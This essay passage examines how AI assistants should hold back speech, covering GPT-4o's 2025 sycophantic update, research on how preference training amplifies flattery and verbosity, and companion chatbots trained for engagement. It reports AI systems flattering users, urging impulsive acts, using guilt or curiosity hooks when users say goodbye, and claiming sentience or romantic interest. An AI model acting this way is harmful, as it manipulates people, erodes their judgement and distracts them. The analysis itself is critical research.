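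These preferences are predictions by people who all came from one car company and had used the assistant for under an hour. They also disagreed with one another, particularly about music and passengers. Wang, Gupta and Martelaro (2025), in *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles*, found even wider differences. They put 22 people in a simulated self-driving car with games, videos or stories on a tablet, and asked at random moments whether it was a good time for a notification. People said yes to 63% of about 700 prompts, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Some participants were always available, and some put their own activity first. For others, the answer depended on what was happening in the game or story, or on their state of mind.

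These differences are so large that any default will be wrong for many people, and the BMW participants strongly favoured a simple way to override it. One said, "I should be able to tell it not to talk". A mute command is safer than the "continue" command discussed earlier, because a driver who silences a list of restaurants at the wrong moment loses very little. The mute command should still let urgent warnings through.

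Waymo leaves most of this to the rider. Gemini stays inactive until someone presses its icon, and a setting called Calm Mode dims the screen and shows minimal trip information. The blogger wongmjane found instructions for the assistant in the code of Waymo's app before the assistant was released, and published them in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. They limited answers to spoken questions to one or two sentences and told the assistant to be "unobtrusive". It was to answer "be quiet" with a short phrase such as "Okay, I'll be quiet now", but "Stop" alone with a 24-word sentence explaining which button to press.

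## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Waymo can instruct Gemini to be unobtrusive, but how the model responds also depends on habits it learned in training. The best-documented case of training making such habits worse is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added users' approval to its training signals, and the updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

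### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

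OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its more detailed second account, on 2 May, described worse behaviour. The model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

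Giving more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can weaken the primary signal's influence even if that signal doesn't change. Suppose a flattering reply scores −1 on the primary signal and +1.5 on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the total is −0.5 and training discourages flattery. With equal weights, the total is +0.25 and training encourages it. OpenAI didn't publish its signal weights or compare the update with and without the thumbs data, so the data probably contributed to the flattery, but this isn't proven.

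### Why OpenAI released it

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk with it, and runs an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of people using the existing one. The update did well on the test questions and in the A/B test. Some of the staff said it felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although its written specification of how its models should behave discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the trial users' reactions than to the staff's doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

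The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It was poorly suited to catching the problem because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes usage as a larger factor in the decision. Four employees told the reporters that trial users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH had seemed off to the team. It validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to keep the conversation going. According to the reporters, OpenAI then put performance metrics ahead of the team's concerns.

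OpenAI has confirmed some of this. Its second account lists usage patterns among the A/B measures, and its post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. The same post plays down time spent as a measure of success. None of these accounts says that HH raised daily return or that return figures decided the release. The remark about prolonging conversation, which matters most for restraint, comes from one unnamed employee.

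After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, an early trial phase for volunteers, and training that heavily weights long-term satisfaction. Under these rules, a tester who found an assistant too talkative could in principle delay a launch. But a tester at a desk, like a rater, can't see how the talk would affect a driver.

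The commercial pressure continued. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo of goals. One goal was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Sycophancy can start with the people who rate replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of existing preference data, in which raters were more likely to choose replies that matched a user's views. A reward model trained on such choices learns to score agreement higher, and training the assistant to raise that score can turn the raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree.

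Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the last step mathematically. Training usually seeks a high reward while keeping the model close to where it started. In the ideal case, each possible reply ends up with

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard training pushes for reward.

If raters choose a reply that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time, the standard preference formula from the first section gives the agreeing reply a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that began by agreeing 30% of the time would agree 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10, even though raters chose agreement only 60% of the time.

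This example assumes that all agreeing replies score the same. When scores vary, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can push a model trained hard towards agreement, even if corrections score higher on average. But if raters reward corrections enough, the same process makes the model correct people more, and a model that almost never endorsed the mistake before training will barely change. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising above its starting level.

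The amplification result holds for any trait of a reply, including its length or a question at the end, which Cho's listeners often liked. If raters slightly prefer replies that offer to do more, training can lead the model to make such offers routinely.

### Whether training still favours length

For years, length was the clearest example of a reward model learning to reward the wrong thing. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that preference training had brought to chat models. Raters had tended to choose longer replies, and the reward models had learned to favor them.

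Training can still make replies longer than they need to be. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard training method doubled the average length of replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a chat benchmark. A corrected method produced comparable or better gains in quality with an average of 1,178 tokens, so nearly all of the extra length was unnecessary.

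Newer reward models don't all lean this way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on answers to school maths problems. It compared wrong answers of about 184 words with correct answers in two versions, a concise one averaging 171 words and a padded one averaging 477. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had overcorrected and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. An assistant trained today could therefore learn to say too much or too little, depending on its reward model.

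Agreement with users has proved harder to remove than length bias. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of the text, but doing the same for agreement also removed some agreement with users who were right.

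The obvious fix for wordiness, charging the model for every word, has side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the reward

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (tokens ÷ 100).

At the highest penalty, λ = 8, replies averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it. Accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose slightly. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model pushed to be brief cuts its hedges first. For a nurse asking about a dose, a short answer that leaves out "check this" could be worse than a long one that includes it.

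Brevity doesn't prevent flattery either, since endorsing someone's behaviour takes less explanation than criticising it. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After allowing for the model and the prompt, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

A flat length penalty also charges the same for a sentence in a parked car as for one during a merge.

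### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. That figure seems to be in percentage points, because it matches the average of three separate results and one of the human baselines was zero. On general requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. The models also affirmed 51% of Reddit posters whom the community had judged in the wrong, and 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature.

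The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who got flattery rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. In the other experiments, neither a warmer tone nor being told that the advice came from a human changed how right people felt.

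Some of the gap may reflect people's dislike of being criticised, since there was no neutral model for comparison. People also only said they were willing to return, so the result only indirectly supports the employees' claim that HH made users more likely to actually do so.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model, and followed people for longer. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, and asked those with an AI to have 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. By the end, the flattered group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. The difference is small,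 and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the study is better evidence of a subtle shift than of people withdrawing from their friends.

In a separate test, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

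### From flattery to talking too much

None of these people were driving, giving medication or doing anything else that needed their attention. The studies also provide little evidence about how much an assistant talks, because Cheng and colleagues fixed the live conversations at eight turns, and Ibrahim and colleagues required at least seven and stopped them at 20. In another of their experiments, people who had one conversation with a flattering model were more likely than those with a neutral one to feel that they had talked the problem through enough, so flattery may shorten some conversations.

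The claim that training on approval makes assistants talk too much when users need to focus elsewhere is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Training amplifies whatever raters like, which may include thorough answers that would distract a driver, since the raters don't experience that distraction themselves. OpenAI's new signal rewarded approval in general, whereas some makers of companion chatbots have rewarded conversation length directly.

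Relying on thumbs ratings in a car would probably make badly timed replies even harder to detect. A driver annoyed by a long answer during a merge can't safely look for the thumbs-down button, and may have forgotten the answer by the time the road is clear. The worst-timed replies would therefore be the least likely to get a bad rating. If the driver gave a thumbs-up later at the hotel, it would reward the restaurant tip, and the developer would learn nothing about the merge.

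Researchers could test the inference fairly directly in a driving simulator. They could have drivers talk to versions of the same model from before and after its preference training, then compare how much each version says, how often it ends with a question and how many DRT signals the drivers miss.

### When satisfaction is a good guide

OpenAI defends its approach by arguing that people come back to a product because it helps them. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and someone whose code now runs has good reason to be pleased. OpenAI also points out that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Daily return is a better target than time spent in this respect, because a driver who gets a good restaurant recommendation in one line may well ask again tomorrow.

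This defence works best when users can judge the result at the time they give the rating. The shopping chatbot in the first section lost much of its approval once people learned whether their purchases met their needs, but drivers may never learn what they failed to notice. And if the employees' account of HH is right, flattery also made users more likely to return each day, so daily return can't distinguish a useful assistant from an ingratiating one.

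Waiting longer before asking people what they think may not solve this. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. Some protested that its successor was cold. These users were a small, devoted minority, but they show that people can stay satisfied for a long time with a model criticised for being too agreeable. The flattered group in the three-week study also felt more understood over time.

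Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and could choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The paper suggests three kinds of training signal:

- **Signs in a single reply.** A rater or model checks for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. This is the cheapest option, but researchers would have to show that the signs predict real outcomes.
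- **Predicted outcomes.** A second model learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and its predictions guide training.
- **Whole conversations compared.** Developers follow people up later and favour the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. This is the most direct signal and the most expensive.

The proposal faces serious objections. An assistant trained to improve people's lives may lecture them, its developers have to decide what a good life involves, and following up with users for weeks means collecting sensitive data. Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode would be optional, that it would briefly explain any pushback, and that users could overrule it. They want follow-up data to be minimal and voluntary. These safeguards are sensible, but the paper argues for building such a mode and doesn't test one.

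The proposal would also change little in the slip road case. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for information retrieval, coding and other productivity tasks, and a request for a restaurant is one of those tasks. The harm comes from the answer's timing, even when the answer is good.

Their second kind of signal could still be useful in a car. It would be easier to build there than for life advice, because late braking shows up within seconds, while a developer may wait months to learn whether advice about a marriage was good. Developers could use recordings of the assistant's speech and the driving to train a model to predict which replies tend to come before late braking, then penalise those replies when training the assistant.

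## Companion chatbots that prolong conversations

Some makers of companion chatbots, which people use for company or entertainment, have built them to keep conversations going. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research did this. Chai's app, which already had millions of daily users, offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. The company's researchers called engagement and entertainment "the critical property to optimise for social chatbots".

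### Turning continued chat into a reward

Chai judged replies by whether users kept talking, rather than paying raters to compare them. It labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and as not engaging otherwise. K = 2 worked best. With that setting, the first ten replies in a 12-reply conversation would count as engaging and the last two as not engaging, regardless of their content.

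The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these labels:

R(reply) = P(the user sends at least K more messages, given the reply and the conversation so far)

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model the developers had trained further on novels. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method changes behaviour less than reinforcement learning can, because it only chooses among replies the chatbot might have written anyway. A reply the chatbot would write 5% of the time can appear at most 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of the time.

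In a live test, a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations 51% longer, measured by the number of user messages. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 70%. The paper is a rough draft in which some results still read "X%", so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

The label doesn't reflect why a conversation ended. The last two replies count as failures whether the user got bored or their bus arrived. In a car, this would penalize restraint. If an assistant said "I'll wait until you've merged" and the driver then drove on in silence, the reward model would be trained to score that reply as a failure. Chai also found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and by two seconds, 6%. A company that judged a car assistant by conversation length could easily mistake deferral for a fault.

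Training on users' approval lengthened conversations less. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings, the highest available, lengthened them by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Models trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9% to 10%. This is some evidence against the idea that training on approval will keep people talking, though Chai counted users' messages, not the length of the chatbot's replies.

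Irvine and colleagues then compared three reward models over 30 days, testing each on a separate group of new users. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. The second predicted whether the user would refrain from pressing "retry", the button for getting a different reply. The third predicted both.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
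|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of new users were normally still active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would bring that to about 13%.

Training on continued chat alone produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. Irvine and colleagues say retention is often what companies most want to improve, so conversation length was a poor target even for Chai's own purposes. People press retry when they dislike a reply, so the second model probably brought them back by avoiding bad replies. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so it is unclear whether adding continued chat improved retention. None of the tests measured whether users were better off.

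### When the user says goodbye

A goodbye is about the easiest sign for an assistant to recognize that a user wants to turn to something else, because the user has said so. The user may be leaving to drive, collect a child or sleep, and the assistant can show restraint by only saying goodbye back.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a character and then send a preset goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. The abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", although GPT-4o sent them.

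Two coders looked for six tactics: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and claiming to hold the user back. They found at least one in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, an app for mental health and wellness, used none of the tactics.

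Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published a method of training for longer conversations. Its system may have changed since 2023, but training for length evidently doesn't have to produce a chatbot that makes users feel guilty every time they say goodbye. Manipulative replies to goodbyes can also have other causes. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a jealous or dramatic character may object to a goodbye as part of the role.

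To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies, though the neutral one was worded more plainly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

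| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Time before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 s | 46 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 s | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 s | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 s | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 s | 48 |
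| Guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 s | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The curiosity hook kept them for about 80 extra seconds. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, is based on message counts, and it is so large partly because people who got the neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote back.

Many of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that had continued after one of the tactics. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were going, and in 43% the participant was polite. "You take care of yourself too", one told the chatbot. A company that counts messages would record these replies as engagement. Chai's label with K = 1 would count a guilt-laden reply from the chatbot as a success if the user answered "I really have to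 go".

The researchers also asked how people had felt when they read the reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages under all five tactics, as did curiosity under the curiosity hook, but enjoyment did not explain them under any tactic. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

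Guilt looks bad for business, since it added 26 seconds but raised the intention to quit from 46 to 70. The curiosity hook is harder to discourage because it held people longest and did not make them any keener to quit. A company that tracks only usage and complaints might see no reason to remove it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

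The participants were in a paid session with nowhere else to be, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The experiment therefore can't show how long a hook would keep someone who had to leave. That person might ignore it, or might leave on time but wonder about the "one more thing" while driving, a distraction that wouldn't show up in the message count.

An assistant can have good reasons to say more after a user says goodbye. If the user has left the oven on, "Your oven is still on" is worth a few seconds, and the assistant can say this in the same reply as its goodbye. If it says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" instead, the user has to reply to find out whether it was worth hearing.

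### Romantic messages and longer conversations

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier study in which De Freitas found that about half of Replika users had romantic relationships with their AI companions. Romance also comes up in conversations with general assistants, and some of those conversations go badly wrong.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who, by their own or their families' accounts, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. One had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. A Gemini model labelled the messages for 28 features, such as declarations of romantic interest or claims to be conscious. In a check on 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78%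 of the time.

The researchers then estimated how much conversation followed each kind of message. In simplified form, the model was

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (feature present) + c × (position in the conversation).

When a message expressed romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the remaining conversation was predicted to be more than twice as long as after a message without it. When the chatbot presented itself as sentient, the predicted remainder was more than 1.5 times as long as after a message in which it didn't.

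Romantic messages could predict longer conversations without causing them. A lonely user with a free evening may both flirt more and talk longer. Or a conversation may already have been intimate, and likely to continue, before anyone mentioned love. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. This could have encouraged users to stay, but it also means that users often raised the subject first.

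The group was also highly selected. People volunteered because they had come to harm, many of them through a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who flirted with a chatbot without coming to harm. The doubling seen in these 19 people therefore can't be applied to users in general.

Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic interest in users. A company could test whether this shortens conversations by first making the change for a random half of its users. This would be much safer than adding romance to see whether people talk longer.

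### Padding and teasers in general assistants

General assistants have milder ways to prolong a conversation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call one of them "interaction padding", meaning needlessly wordy replies and excessive follow-up questions. They showed 34 people, all under 30, pairs of replies to the same request, one plain and one manipulative. In the padding example, the manipulative reply was an overlong explanation of a simple coding bug.

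Only 19 of the 34 participants found the padded reply manipulative, compared with 31 for a reply that slipped in product recommendations. One participant called the padding "pointless", while others took it for thoroughness. Those who didn't find it manipulative may have been right, because a bloated explanation can simply be a poor one, and Shi and colleagues leave the developer's intent out of their definition. But if almost half of readers see nothing wrong with padding when a plain reply is beside it, users who see only the padded reply will rarely rate it down.

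Closing questions seem to bother people more when they are trying to end the conversation. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 people in the US who used general assistants for emotional support. One said that "every chat ends with a series of questions". Another told the chatbot to stop and ask nothing more, but it still replied, saying that it wouldn't bother her. A third said the continued questions "really made me spiral worse".

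Participants' diaries record sessions of 15 minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chatbot open in the background while they cooked or worked a shift. Someone chopping vegetables or serving customers has to answer each closing question or decide to ignore it. Vecchione and colleagues, like several participants, attribute the questions to companies' interest in engagement. Interviews with users can't confirm this, because preference training could produce the same behavior if raters like being asked questions.

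In March 2026, OpenAI acted on complaints about a similar habit in ChatGPT. Earlier that month, it had updated ChatGPT's most-used model to make conversation flow better, with fewer "dead ends" (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). According to the news aggregator Particle.news, the company then began rolling out a change to reduce endings such as "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…", which users had called annoying and designed for engagement. Some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

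The teasers work like Jessie's "one more thing", and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable chatbot behaviour, counts such cliffhangers as engagement hooks. People who read a single curiosity hook in the Harvard experiment were no more eager to quit the app. A hook at the end of reply after reply is evidently more irritating, which gives companies some commercial reason to remove them. But that incentive is a weak safeguard for a driver, who may miss a sign because of a single badly timed teaser.

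Removing every question would go too far. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compares conversations where a model asked a curious question with similar ones where it didn't. Users generally wrote more and explored the subject further after curious questions, although results varied between datasets. Because the researchers matched existing conversations instead of assigning questions at random, users who got curious questions may have been more interested to begin with. Still, some questions clearly help. For example, asking which operating system someone uses can save them from reading two wrong answers.

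### Why people come back

Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often say they don't optimise for time spent. OpenAI plays down the importance of time spent in ChatGPT, but tracks whether people return. In Chai's tests, a reward model based on the retry button hardly lengthened conversations but raised by a quarter the number of people still active after a month. So a company can truthfully say that it doesn't aim for long conversations while training its chatbot to become a daily habit.

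The same result is also good evidence for using engagement as a measure of value. If people come back more often because the chatbot gives them fewer bad replies, both the company and its users benefit. Some people also want the conversation itself. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues said that having somewhere to express his feelings made life "a lot less lonely", and others could not afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. Someone with a free evening doesn't need to turn their attention elsewhere, and a chatbot that cut the conversation short would take away something they chose.

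But people also return to things they would rather use less. The participant who felt less lonely had spent hours at a time with his chatbot, and when he cut down he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and thought of his use as an addiction. Others had misgivings but continued because they had nobody else to talk to. Their return visits show that the chatbot was better than the alternatives, which for some were very poor.

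These arguments for engagement are much weaker once the user has said goodbye, because the person has chosen to stop. In the Harvard experiments, hooks extended the conversation without making it more enjoyable. A company could respect the user's decision to leave and still train on the rest of its data. Chai, for example, could leave the reply just before a goodbye unlabelled instead of labelling it bad, and not count messages sent after the goodbye in any reply's favour.

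## From the sterile cockpit to rules for AI assistants

A chatbot company can choose to respect a user's goodbye, and can reverse that policy later. US airlines, by contrast, have been required to limit cockpit talk since 1981, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned unnecessary conversation during the busiest parts of a flight.

The accident most often linked to the ban is the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 on 11 September 1974. The plane was approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, in patchy fog while its pilots chatted about politics and used cars. They lost track of their altitude, and the plane hit the ground about three miles short of the runway. Aviatize's *Sterile Cockpit Rule*, a glossary entry from a maker of flight school software, puts the deaths at 72. An alarm had sounded at 1,000 feet above the ground, but the pilots did not act on it. The National Transportation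 Safety Board (NTSB) blamed poor cockpit discipline and noted that pilots tended to treat that alarm as a nuisance.

The rule came more than six years after this crash and was also a response to other accidents. Aviatize calls the rule a response to Eastern 212, but also says that it followed NTSB analysis of several accidents in which unnecessary conversation played a part. *Sterile Flight Deck*, from the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, also reports that the FAA acted after reviewing a series of accidents.

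### What the rule covers

The sterile cockpit rule, given in full in eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* (1981), applies during "critical phases of flight", which means taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet except cruise. Pilots can read the altitude off an instrument, so nobody has to judge how busy the crew is. The rule is crude, since it covers a dull twenty-minute queue for the runway but not severe turbulence at 35,000 feet.

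During these phases, pilots may not eat, read unrelated material or have "nonessential conversations". They may still do and say whatever the safe operation of the aircraft requires. The FAA did not list every permitted message, so crew members have to use some judgement. For example, a flight attendant who smells something odd in the cabin has to decide whether to call the cockpit.

Under the rule, pilots may not do anything distracting, the captain may not allow it, and the airline may not require it. The airline's duty is the most interesting part for AI companies. The FAA restricted airlines directly instead of relying on individual pilots to refuse their employer. The tasks an airline may not give pilots at these times include ordering galley supplies and making announcements "promoting the air carrier or pointing out sights of interest".

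In 2014, the FAA added a stricter rule for personal phones and laptops. Pilots at their stations may not use them at any point in the flight, except to operate the aircraft or for emergency, safety or work messages under approved procedures. While cruising, a pilot may therefore make small talk with the co-pilot but may not use a phone to chat with an AI assistant.

### Whether pilots obey it

Nobody knows how often pilots break the rule. Investigators normally listen to cockpit recordings only after an accident or a serious incident, so the evidence comes mostly from those flights.

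Ready For Takeoff Podcast's *RFT 588* lists two later crashes alongside Eastern 212. In 2006, the pilots of Comair Flight 5191 chatted while taxiing at Lexington, Kentucky, then tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. In 2009, the pilots of Colgan Air Flight 3407 chatted about unrelated matters while descending towards Buffalo, New York. They lost control of the plane a few minutes later, and 50 people died. The NTSB listed the unnecessary conversation as a contributing factor in both accidents.

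A ban clearly doesn't guarantee silence, since these pilots broke the rule even though they were trained professionals who knew it and whose own lives depended on paying attention. But two crashes among many millions of flights aren't enough evidence to judge whether the rule usually works. A fall in accidents wouldn't prove that it does, because cockpits and training improved over the same years.

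Automation may have made the rule harder to follow. In *Sterile Flight Deck Operations Are More Important Than Ever*, an article from NBAA, the US business aviation association, the head of a charter safety group argues that pilots are more easily distracted now that they spend less time flying by hand. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but the argument also fits drivers of partly automated cars, who have to monitor a system that they rarely have to correct.

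### Alerts that wait for the runway

Aircraft makers have gone further and designed alerting systems that delay most minor alerts during takeoff. An airliner monitors hundreds of possible faults, many of which don't matter in the half minute before it leaves the ground. A minor alert at high speed could startle the pilots into braking when it would be safer to take off.

On many Airbus aircraft, the warning system holds back minor alerts from about 80 knots on the take-off run until the plane has climbed to 1,500 feet, and again from 800 feet on the approach until the plane has slowed to 80 knots on the runway. Serious warnings still come through. If a minor fault is still present when the quiet period ends, the pilots get the alert then.

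Two features of this design would carry over well to an AI assistant. The display shows a short message while alerts are on hold, so the pilots know the silence is deliberate. Engineers also decide in advance whether each alert can wait. A language model can produce any sentence, so its developer can't sort messages one by one, but could sort them by kind, for example by letting collision warnings through and holding restaurant tips.

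The system also helps with the problem seen on Eastern 212, where the crew ignored an alarm, because pilots who rarely hear unnecessary alerts have less reason to dismiss the next one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

An AI assistant's closest equivalent to a cockpit rule is its behaviour specification, the developer's written account of how the model should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

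OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) told its models to keep voice replies to "a reasonable duration for speech" and to answer a clear, discrete question directly, usually without a follow-up question. It also warned that redundant text wastes users' time. In a passage on the side effects of a model's actions, it noted that producing text "may technically consume the user's time and money". This comes close to treating every reply as a burden on the user, but OpenAI was referring to waiting and paying, and the passage is mainly about actions such as deleting files.

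These rules would not have settled what the assistant should do on the slip road. A driver who asks for a restaurant near the hotel has asked a fairly clear question, which calls for only a direct answer. But OpenAI also told voice models to give a short overview when there were many possible solutions and ask whether the user wanted more detail, using the example of a user planning a birthday party. If the assistant handled the restaurant request that way, it would end its answer with a question while the driver was merging.

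In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, and the assistant remarks that it may be hard to concentrate. OpenAI marked this as a violation and called it a "presumptuous judgment". Telling a driver "You seem too busy for this" would probably also be a violation. The fault is in the remark, so the assistant could still have shortened its explanation of the algebra without mentioning the television.

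The 2025 version put most of these rules at the lowest level of authority, called guidelines, which a model may set aside when the context implies that it should. The rules therefore allowed, but did not require, a model that knew its user was merging to cut its answer short.

The 2026 revision retired most of OpenAI's detailed style guidance, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This may well have included the voice rules, which OpenAI had described as style guidelines. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

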